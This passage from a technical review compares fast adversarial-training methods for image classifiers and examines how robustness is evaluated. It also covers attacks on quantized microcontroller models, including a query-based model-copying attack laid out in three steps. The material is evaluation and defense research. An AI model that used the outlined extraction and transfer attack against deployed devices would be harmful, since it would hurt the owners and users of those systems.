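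More PGD steps would not have corrected this, since going from 10 to 50 steps lowered SSAT's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Most of the gap seems to come from the loss that the attack maximizes. Al-Najjar and Jelasity compared losses by attacking published robust models, using automatic step sizes and 100 steps per attack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for Wide ResNet 28-10 models, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2 (the Euclidean length of the change).

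| Dataset and norm | Cross-entropy | Logit ratio | Targeted logit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.29 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 68.27 | 66.21 | 64.02 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 44.06 | 39.59 | 38.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 84.45 | 83.63–83.86 | 83.63 |

In the last row, the logit ratio gave 83.86% on its own and 83.63% in combination with the targeted attack.

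On CIFAR-100, changing only the attack's loss lowers measured accuracy by 4.5 points in the same attack time. Targeting each likely wrong class in turn lowers it by another 0.8 points but takes almost six times as long. Under ℓ∞, a gap of three to six points between a cross-entropy attack and a stronger one therefore seems normal for robust networks, so SSAT's 13-point gap on CIFAR-10 is a warning sign.

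ELLE's mean of 32.46% describes none of its three runs well. If two runs were equally good, the means and standard deviations imply roughly these accuracies (in percent):

| Attack | Two good runs | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 52.7 | 46.7 |
| PGD-20 | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| PGD-50 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
| CR Attack | 47.1 | 25.0 |
| AutoAttack | 47.1 | 3.3 |

The failed network's estimated accuracy under PGD-10 was only six points below that of the good ones, so selecting the best version by PGD-10 accuracy gave little protection. But the failed network's accuracy kept falling as the number of steps rose, while the good runs hardly changed. Testing with both 10 and 50 steps is a simple way to catch this kind of failure.

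*SORA* reports similar gaps between accuracy under PGD-10 and AutoAttack. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM fell from 18.8% to 1.9%. On CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, NuAT fell from 29.4% to 7.1%, although it is the most robust single-step method in the FastAT Benchmark's CIFAR-10 results.

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too. For PGD training without averaging, accuracy was slightly lower under CR Attack than under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 (20.81% against 21.44%) and Tiny ImageNet (16.84% against 17.04%). For most other methods, the two results differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points, which is some evidence that the AutoAttack figures are not far too high.

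### The price in clean accuracy

In the *SORA* tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 93.0% clean accuracy, compared with 78.9% after N-FGSM training. Whether this 14-point loss is worthwhile depends on how often the model is attacked. If an attacker alters a share $p$ of the inputs, the ordinary network, which has no robustness, gets $93.0(1-p)$ percent right. The N-FGSM network, which is 44.0% accurate on altered inputs, gets $78.9(1-p) + 44.0p$ percent right. The two are equal at $p \approx 0.24$. Below that share, the ordinary network makes fewer errors overall, although the errors an attacker chooses may do more harm than others.

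The length of the attack step creates a similar trade-off within a single method. The next table shows SORA's results, in percentages, for different maximum step lengths.

| Maximum step | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-10 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5ε | 83.97 | 45.70 | 58.41 | 24.63 |
| 2ε | 79.84 | 48.70 | 54.06 | 26.29 |
| 2.5ε | 75.87 | 49.36 | 50.98 | 27.05 |

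On CIFAR-10, the first increase lowers clean accuracy by 4.1 points and raises robust accuracy by 3.0 points. The second lowers clean accuracy by another 4.0 points but raises robust accuracy by only 0.7.

Pan and Yao observe that the methods with the highest clean accuracy, SSAT, GAT and FGSM-PCO, are among the least robust. This is true on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet but only partly on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, GAT, which uses a modified attack loss to guide training, has 85.10% clean accuracy and 49.15% accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with PGD training with averaging, GAT is 2.7 points more accurate on clean images and 1.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack, and it takes 41% of the time.

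### Harder datasets

The same comparison on the benchmark's two harder datasets gives the following results. Each pair is clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Hours on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 49.00 / 21.42 | 43.91 / 16.33 | 2.3 |
| N-FGSM | 53.22 / 24.86 | 47.50 / 18.79 | 2.3 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 54.79 / 26.20 | 43.63 / 18.74 | 2.8 |
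| LIET | 50.47 / 26.64 | 44.80 / 19.88 | 3.2 |
| NuAT | 52.63 / 14.41 | 26.63 / 10.20 | 4.3 |
| SSAT | 66.79 / 18.83 | 59.82 / 11.94 | 2.6 |
| GAT | 65.52 / 22.06 | 57.33 / 11.33 | 4.0 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 57.62 / 26.90 | 48.07 / 19.77 | 7.9 |

LIET is again about as accurate as PGD training under AutoAttack, and its 0.1-point lead on Tiny ImageNet is too small to be meaningful. But its clean accuracy is seven points lower than that of PGD training on CIFAR-100 and three points lower on Tiny ImageNet. N-FGSM balances clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack better on Tiny ImageNet, where it is within a point of PGD training on both and takes less than a third of the time to train.

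Pan and Yao conclude that the methods rank broadly the same across datasets. NuAT is a clear exception. It has the second-highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 but the lowest on both harder datasets, so a developer cannot safely choose a method from its CIFAR-10 score alone.

Results on medical images vary even more. On PathMNIST, PGD-10 training reached 50.7% under AutoAttack with a PreAct ResNet-18, and PGD-2 training reached 40.8%. SORA, the best single-step method in that test, reached 35.5%, about five points less than PGD-2 training, which uses just one more attack step. On TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, N-FGSM reached 48.2% and PGD-10 training reached 48.6%, while FGSM-RS reached only 0.1%. The large gap between PGD-10 training and the best single-step method on PathMNIST evidently does not occur on all medical images.

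The SORA experiments also included small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, neither plain FGSM nor FGSM-RS collapsed, and both reached about 22% under AutoAttack, the same as PGD-2. On PathMNIST, they scored 8.0% and 7.2%, compared with 43.1% for PGD-2. Transformers may be less prone to collapse on some data, but these networks were trained on small datasets and were much less accurate than the convolutional ones.

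### Larger and smaller budgets

An attacker can use a different budget from the one used in training. *SORA* reports PGD tests at five budgets on CIFAR-10 networks trained with the usual 8/255. TRADES in the table is a multi-step method that also penalizes differences between the predictions for the original and altered images.

| Training | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
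| ATAS | 74.26 | 60.83 | 36.61 | 16.59 | 6.21 |
| FGSM-RS | 71.76 | 62.72 | 41.89 | 24.40 | 10.64 |
| N-FGSM | 69.08 | 61.35 | 44.31 | 27.94 | 14.21 |
| SORA | 68.97 | 62.72 | 43.97 | 28.45 | 14.17 |
| PGD-10 | 70.50 | 63.10 | 45.94 | 30.32 | 16.96 |
| TRADES | 69.05 | 61.16 | 45.87 | 32.59 | 20.05 |

FGSM-RS is 1.3 points more robust than PGD-10 training at 3/255 but 6.3 points less robust at 17/255. Much of the advantage at small budgets probably comes from higher clean accuracy, which matters more when the attack is weak. ATAS has the best result at the smallest budget and the worst at the largest. These results use PGD attacks, so AutoAttack would probably lower all of them.

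The same tests included a collapsed FGSM network. Its accuracy under FGSM was 38% at 3/255 and 91% at 5/255, while its accuracy under PGD was below 0.2% at both budgets. An FGSM test at a single budget could therefore make this network look mediocre or excellent, depending on the budget.

Training at a larger budget is harder. With N-FGSM at 4/255, a PreAct ResNet-18 reached 87.4% clean accuracy and 66.4% under PGD-10 at the same budget. At 12/255, the figures were 69.4% and 37.5%. SORA had almost the same robust accuracy at 12/255 and 2.8 points more clean accuracy. At 16/255, SORA's clean accuracy was 67.7%, 6.5 points above N-FGSM's, but its robust accuracy was 27.1%, 2.1 points below N-FGSM's, so neither method is clearly better.

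ImageNet results at larger budgets are less consistent. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports the following accuracies for ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained for 15 epochs from ordinary pretrained weights. Each pair gives the percent accuracy on clean images, then under PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 54.72 / 38.21 | 48.50 / 25.86 | 48.55 / 0.08 |
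| FGSM-RS | 56.29 / 36.86 | 50.81 / 25.12 | 47.67 / 16.49 |
| N-FGSM | 54.39 / 38.07 | 47.56 / 26.28 | 47.70 / 17.12 |
| Adaptive ℓp-FGSM | 53.18 / 37.94 | 48.42 / 28.35 | 48.61 / 19.79 |

At 6/255, plain FGSM collapsed and FGSM-RS did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the reverse at the same budget. Different training recipes may explain the contradiction, but it also supports their suspicion that which ImageNet run collapses depends partly on chance. The lead of adaptive ℓp-FGSM also calls for caution, because the first three rows come from an earlier paper by the developers of N-FGSM.

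### Other norms

The FastAT Benchmark does not cover other norms, and there is little evidence elsewhere. The ℓ2 version of SORA, trained with a budget of 0.5, reached 81.9% clean accuracy and 53.7% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it reached 56.8% and 30.2%, respectively. These results include no comparison with other methods and no evaluation with AutoAttack.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that single-step ℓ2 training stayed stable on CIFAR-10 while ℓ∞ training collapsed. The budgets were very different in size, though. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values has an ℓ2 length of

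$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

The ℓ2 budget in the experiment was 32/255, or about 0.13, which is 14 times shorter. Spread evenly over the image, it would change each value by 0.6/255. Plain FGSM is stable at ℓ∞ budgets several times larger, so the comparison doesn't show that ℓ2 training is inherently safer. Even SORA's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 corresponds to only 2.3/255 per value.

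A method can also look equal to PGD training under one norm and far worse under another. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) proposes a penalty that needs no attack during training and tests it on MNIST. At a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.01, the network kept 99.27% accuracy, compared with 99.20% after 40-step PGD training. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, it was 35 points behind PGD training. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so that ℓ∞ budget allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to $\sqrt{784} \times 0.15 = 4.2$. The small ℓ2 test was too easy to separate the two methods, and testing a single-step method only at a small budget could hide a similar gap.

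## Robustness of small and quantized models

Rounding a network's numbers to 8 bits seems to preserve most of the robustness it gained in training. It is less clear how much robustness a very small network can gain, or how to measure robustness after quantization. Rounding blocks the gradients that attacks rely on, so an 8-bit model can look robust even without adversarial training.

### Why small networks struggle with adversarial training

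Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST network could learn the digits from unaltered images but failed at adversarial training. Its capacity, the range of decision boundaries it could form, was too small.

A model can have enough capacity to classify clean inputs but too little to classify them robustly, as a small example shows. Two points of class A lie at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and one point of class B lies at (0.5, 0.1). A horizontal line at height 0.05 separates the classes. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.2, each point becomes a square 0.4 wide. The squares don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but the B square lies partly between the two A squares, so no straight line can separate the classes.

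A linear classifier can either label all three points correctly but fail on all of them under attack, or withstand the attack on two points but mislabel the third even without an attack. Two hidden units are enough to avoid this tradeoff, because the network can then output B whenever the first coordinate is between 0.25 and 0.75.

Costa and Pinto measured the downsides of adversarial training for three microcontroller-sized models. An eight-layer residual network (ResNet-8) classifies CIFAR-10 images. A small convolutional network detects people in photographs from the Visual Wake Words dataset, and a similar one identifies diseases of coffee plants. The adversarial training used 10-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.008, or about 2/255.

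| Task | Classes | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Clean accuracy, PGD training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.3 | 82.2 |
| Visual Wake Words | 2 | 91.3 | 78.7 |
| Coffee plants | 4 | 97.0 | 95.9 |

Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, raised the error rate on unaltered Visual Wake Words images from 8.7% to 21.3%. The ResNet-8 lost 6.1 points of accuracy at the same budget. In the *SORA* tests, a much larger ResNet-18 trained with N-FGSM at twice that budget lost slightly less, scoring 5.6 points below an ordinary ResNet-18.

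This fits the capacity explanation but does not prove it, because the two studies used different training methods, and Costa and Pinto did not train wider versions of the same networks. The coffee model lost hardly anything, so a small network may have spare capacity on an easy task.

### What PGD training retains after quantization

Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, give the usual formula for quantization. It turns a real number $r$ into an integer $q$, which stands for the value $\hat r$:

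$$q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{r}{s}\right) - z, \qquad \hat r = s\,(q + z), \qquad s = \frac{\beta - \alpha}{2^b - 1}$$

The integer $z$ is a fixed offset, $b$ is the number of bits, and the range from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ covers the values to be stored. For weights between −1 and 1, the rounding error is at most 0.067 with 4 bits, 0.004 with 8 bits and 0.000015 with 16 bits.

Costa and Pinto trained each model in 32-bit floating point and then converted it to 16-bit and 8-bit integers for TensorFlow Lite Micro, a widely used library for microcontrollers. They ran AutoAttack on the floating-point model and tested the integer models on the resulting images after rounding them. This is a strong transfer attack because the attacker has a copy of the model that differs only in the rounding. The table gives accuracies in percent.

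| Task | Training | Clean, 8-bit | AutoAttack, float | AutoAttack, 16-bit | AutoAttack, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 87.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 81.8 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| Visual Wake Words | Ordinary | 91.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Visual Wake Words | PGD | 78.5 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Coffee plants | Ordinary | 97.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Coffee plants | PGD | 96.0 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 76.9 |

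PGD training made a large difference, and the advantage survived quantization on all three tasks. The 8-bit models score a few points higher than the floating-point ones, probably because the attack was not tailored to them. The floating-point score is therefore the safer estimate. (On Visual Wake Words, the PGD-trained models score higher under attack than on unaltered images, which is impossible on the same images, so the two tests presumably used different samples.)

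However, the attack budget was very small, at 0.004 (1/255) for the first two tasks and 0.009 (2.3/255) for the coffee plants. The PGD-trained ResNet-8 kept 69.3% accuracy at 1/255. In the *SORA* tests, a larger network trained with PGD-10 kept about the same accuracy, 70.5%, at 3/255, although those tests used PGD rather than AutoAttack.

The Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ attack can exceed this budget because it has no fixed limit. It searches for the smallest change that causes an error. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, its largest change per image averaged about 0.02, or 5/255. Accuracy fell to 2.0% in floating point, 3.5% with 16 bits and 18.0% with 8 bits. This small network therefore seems to lose its robustness somewhere between 1/255 and 5/255, well below the budget in most published tests.

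Costa and Pinto tested three other training-based defenses. The next table compares all four on CIFAR-10. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the last column gives the average ℓ2 distance it had to move an image to change the floating-point model's prediction.

| Training | Clean, 8-bit (%) | AutoAttack, 8-bit (%) | Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞, 8-bit (%) | Distance to boundary |
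|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 0.08 |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6 | 65.7 | 5.0 | 0.09 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 0.08 |
| PGD | 81.8 | 73.2 | 18.0 | 0.42 |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 81.3 | 72.3 | 19.0 | 0.45 |

Sinkhorn adversarial training also uses PGD, but its loss brings a network's internal representations of original and altered images closer together. Its results are close to those of ordinary PGD training. Both methods moved the decision boundary about five times farther from the images.

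Ensemble adversarial training needs the least computation of the adversarial methods because it takes its adversarial examples from other networks instead of running a new attack at every step. It gave no protection against AutoAttack, though Costa and Pinto suggest that stronger examples would have helped. The result is discouraging for low-cost training, but it provides little evidence about FGSM-RS, which attacks the current network on every batch.

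Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's smoothed output probabilities. The resulting network looks robust under AutoAttack, but its decision boundary is hardly farther from the inputs than after ordinary training. Gradient masking probably explains this, so even AutoAttack results need to be checked with a second attack.

The last two of the six defenses filter the input. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colors and smooths the image, and Pixel Defend uses a second network to reconstruct it. With Feature Squeezing, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the coffee model kept only 14.4%. These tests reused adversarial images made for the undefended networks, so an attacker who knew about the filter could probably do better. Pixel Defend is impractical on a microcontroller because its second network has over two million parameters.

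### How rounding imitates robustness

Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function, so the gradient an attacker measures is either zero or far too large. Suppose a layer rounds its outputs to multiples of 0.1. If an attacker's change to a pixel raises an output from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5, so the rest of the network receives the same input and the attacker measures a gradient of zero. If the output instead rises from 0.549 to 0.551, the rounded value jumps from 0.5 to 0.6, and the measured slope is 50 instead of 1.

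Costa and Pinto estimated gradients for the CIFAR-10 models by making small changes to the input and comparing the outputs. On average, 70% of the gradient entries were zero for the floating-point model, 73% for the 16-bit model and 88% for the 8-bit model.

Score-based attacks don't need the model's gradients, but they compare its output scores before and after a change to the input, and rounding can make these scores identical. ZOO, which estimates gradients from such comparisons, failed completely on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model. The next table shows how accurate the undefended 8-bit models were when these attacks targeted them directly and when the adversarial images were generated using the floating-point model.

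| Attack | CIFAR-10, direct / transferred (%) | Visual Wake Words, direct / transferred (%) | Coffee plants, direct / transferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 87.5 / 39.6 | 84.0 / 64.0 | 97.0 / 92.0 |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 67.8 / 56.3 | 64.6 / 51.7 | 65.2 / 38.9 |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 82.3 / 29.9 | 86.0 / 67.7 | 78.7 / 59.9 |

The transferred images were more effective than the direct attacks in all nine cases, even though the direct attacks had access to the target model. Square Attack is normally a useful check for gradient masking, but on a quantized network it can fail for a similar reason to the gradient attacks.

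Direct attacks can reverse the robustness ranking of two models. Under direct ℓ∞ Square Attack, the PGD-trained 8-bit CIFAR-10 model kept 79.0% accuracy while the undefended one kept 82.3%, which, taken at face value, would mean that adversarial training made the model less robust.

Costa and Pinto conclude that lower precision moves the decision boundary farther from the images. Part of their evidence is that Boundary Attack, a label-only attack, needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.38 on the undefended 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, compared with 0.19 in floating point. But AutoAttack reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy to 9.8% with changes of at most about 0.22 per image, so most images could be misclassified with much smaller changes than Boundary Attack found. The larger distances seem to be due more to Boundary Attack's failure to find these smaller changes than to greater robustness in the model.

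Rounding the input removes some adversarial changes. If one step of the 8-bit input corresponds to one brightness level, any change of less than half a level disappears. The table shows the average change that four white-box attacks on the undefended CIFAR-10 model made to each pixel value.

| Attack | Average change (in 255ths) | Accuracy, float (%) | Accuracy, 16-bit (%) | Accuracy, 8-bit (%) |
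|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.24 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepFool | 0.27 | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| AutoAttack | 0.78 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |

The 8-bit model resisted the two attacks whose average changes were below half a level, but not the other two. Rounding the input can't explain the 16-bit results, because 16-bit steps are 257 times finer. The first two attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so a slight difference between the models can put an image back on the correct side. An attacker can overcome both rounding and differences between the models by making slightly larger changes than necessary.

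Costa and Pinto also offer gradient misalignment as an explanation for poor transfer. They converted the integer models back to floating point and compared their gradients with those of the original models. The cosine similarity was 0.99 for the coffee models but 0.00 for the other two tasks. If the gradients were unrelated, AutoAttack's examples should hardly have worked on the integer models, yet they were almost as effective there as on the originals. The gradient comparison may therefore have been flawed.

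A developer who wants a trustworthy measure of robustness should therefore attack the floating-point model, round the adversarial images, and test them on the integer model. Attacking the integer model directly is still worthwhile, as long as an image counts as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails.

### Attacking a copy of the model

An attacker who buys a device may not have the floating-point model. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, showed that querying the device can be enough. They assumed that the attacker can feed images into the chip in place of the camera's and observe only the predicted class. The attack has three steps:

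1. Send 50,000 images to the device and record its answers.
2. Use these answers to train a larger floating-point network to imitate the device.
3. Run FGSM or PGD on this copy and show the resulting images to the device.

The copies agreed with the CIFAR-10 model on about 83% of images and with the Visual Wake Words model on 79% to 82%. The table shows percent accuracy on 1,000 test images at a budget of 8/255.

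| Target | Clean | FGSM on the copy | PGD on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 85.3 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-10, float | 84.8 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Visual Wake Words, 8-bit | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.7 |
| Visual Wake Words, float | 86.5 | 75.5 | 74.4 |

PGD cut the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 47.3 points. Huckelberry and colleagues contrast this with a drop of 19.7 points for the best score-based attack, the ℓ2 version of Square Attack. The 19.7-point drop comes from Costa and Pinto's experiments, where the model started at 87.5% accuracy and the attack was limited to an ℓ2 budget of 1. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, so the 28-point difference overstates the advantage of copying the model.

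In Costa and Pinto's tests, Boundary Attack and GeoDA, another label-only attack, lowered accuracy even more, by 81.0 and 74.5 points respectively. But they need thousands of queries for every image, while making the copy takes 50,000 queries only once. Huckelberry and colleagues measured query times on three microcontroller boards and estimated that 50,000 queries take half an hour to 3.4 hours. They estimated 9 to 136 hours for Square Attack on the same CIFAR-10 model. A copy also lets the attacker prepare images for every device that runs the same model, and many of these devices are hard to update.

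Huckelberry and colleagues' attack lowered the floating-point CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 44.6 points, almost as much as the quantized model's, so their results don't support their claim that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. Quantization does explain why the competing score-based attacks failed, since they worked far better on floating-point models. The experiment mainly shows that rounding gives little protection against an attacker who can avoid it.

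The attack also favored the attacker somewhat, because the 50,000 queries came from the dataset's own training images. An attacker in the field might have to use less suitable ones. But an attacker with the original floating-point weights could do much more damage. Costa and Pinto's AutoAttack examples left the 8-bit model with 9.8% accuracy at an eighth of the budget.

Huckelberry and colleagues do not describe any of the target models as adversarially trained, so the drop to 38% is not evidence of how well adversarial training holds up. Mądry and colleagues' transfer tests on a much larger network suggest it would help, although an attacker could do more damage by adversarially training their copy of the model too.

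### Adversarial fine-tuning of compressed networks

To save computation, Thorsteinsson and colleagues reversed the usual order by compressing a normally trained network before training it adversarially for only three epochs. They compressed it with either 8-bit quantization or pruning, which removes the convolutional filters with the smallest weights. They used 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

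The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as pairs of clean and robust accuracy, in percent. Without compression, the adversarially trained network reached 85.7 / 57.2.

| Original training | Compression | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8-bit | 88.2 / 0.1 | 90.8 / 0.0 | 84.2 / 60.0 |
| Ordinary | Pruned | 86.7 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 0.0 | 82.0 / 57.0 |
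| Adversarial | 8-bit | 85.6 / 58.1 | 90.8 / 4.0 | 84.3 / 57.2 |
| Adversarial | Pruned | 75.0 / 35.3 | 89.3 / 3.3 | 83.2 / 57.1 |

Quantization alone left the robust network's accuracy almost unchanged, which agrees with Costa and Pinto's results on much smaller models. Pruning lowered its robust accuracy by about 22 points, which adversarial fine-tuning then restored.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the quantized network's clean accuracy by five points but lowered its robust accuracy from 58.1% to 4.0%. A device that fine-tunes a robust model on local data without adversarial examples could lose its robustness in the same way, and measuring only clean accuracy would not reveal the loss.

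The robust accuracies are probably too high, because they appear to come from the same 20-step PGD attack that the training used. A robust accuracy of 60% after three epochs would also be well above the 50.7% that Wong and colleagues reached with much longer PGD-7 training under a stronger attack.

Thorsteinsson and colleagues tested a larger network, a WideResNet-50, against the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. This is a stronger test than the previous one, though the full AutoAttack ensemble could lower robust accuracy further. The table again gives clean and robust accuracy in percent.

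| Dataset | Adversarial training, uncompressed | 8-bit, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 / 92.2 | 99.1 / 92.4 |
| SVHN | 89.5 / 38.4 | 90.9 / 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.9 / 20.0 | 80.9 / 20.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.1 / 3.1 | 49.5 / 4.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 63.9 / 0.4 | 62.7 / 0.4 |

Three epochs of fine-tuning matched full adversarial training on every dataset, but full adversarial training itself performed poorly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. In the FastAT Benchmark, PGD training reached 44% to 50% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 20% for Thorsteinsson and colleagues, who trained for only 20 epochs and describe their adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as suboptimal. Matching these results is not strong evidence that fine-tuning can replace full training. The paper's appendix also gives different CIFAR-10 figures for the quantized network,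 65.2% clean and 17.1% robust accuracy, so the 20.8% figure is uncertain.

On CIFAR-10, full adversarial training took about 118 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for fine-tuning the uncompressed network and about 10 minutes for fine-tuning a compressed one. The fine-tuning times exclude ordinary training, which is also needed unless a trained network is already available.

Three epochs of fine-tuning with 20-step PGD take 63 passes through the dataset, about as many as the 60 in Wong and colleagues' 30-epoch FGSM-RS run. That run trained a network from scratch and reached 43% to 44% accuracy under strong attacks. The networks and training recipes differ, but these results don't suggest that a few epochs of PGD fine-tuning are a better use of the same computation.

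These networks are also too large for a microcontroller. Even with 8-bit weights, a ResNet-18 needs about 11 MB, while the chips in Costa and Pinto's study have a few megabytes at most.

### Fewer than 8 bits

Very low precision is riskier, especially for small networks. Thorsteinsson and colleagues tried quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training. With 4-bit numbers, a ResNet-18 kept its clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fairly well, but an eight-layer network failed on Fashion-MNIST, an easier task. A large network may have enough redundancy to tolerate the coarser rounding.

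Costa and Pinto cite a similar finding from earlier work by Song and colleagues, in which adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable below 5 bits than at full precision. Costa and Pinto also describe Defensive Quantization, a method by Ji Lin and colleagues that limits how much a network can amplify a change in its input. The limit matters because small errors can grow from layer to layer. If each of eight layers amplifies an error by a factor of 1.2, the error ends up 4.3 times as large, whereas a factor of 0.95 shrinks it by a third. The method works with or without adversarial training.

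### Single-step training on small quantized models

Costa and Pinto did not include FGSM-RS among their six defenses, and neither they nor Thorsteinsson and colleagues tested a successor such as N-FGSM or SORA. Their evidence that robustness survives 8-bit rounding therefore comes from multi-step training. Rounding the weights should affect a network trained with FGSM-RS in much the same way, if the network is robust to begin with.

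After quantization, direct attacks on the integer model may no longer reveal catastrophic overfitting. Developers therefore have to run the PGD check on the floating-point network before quantizing it, and then further test the finished model with AutoAttack examples generated on the floating-point network.
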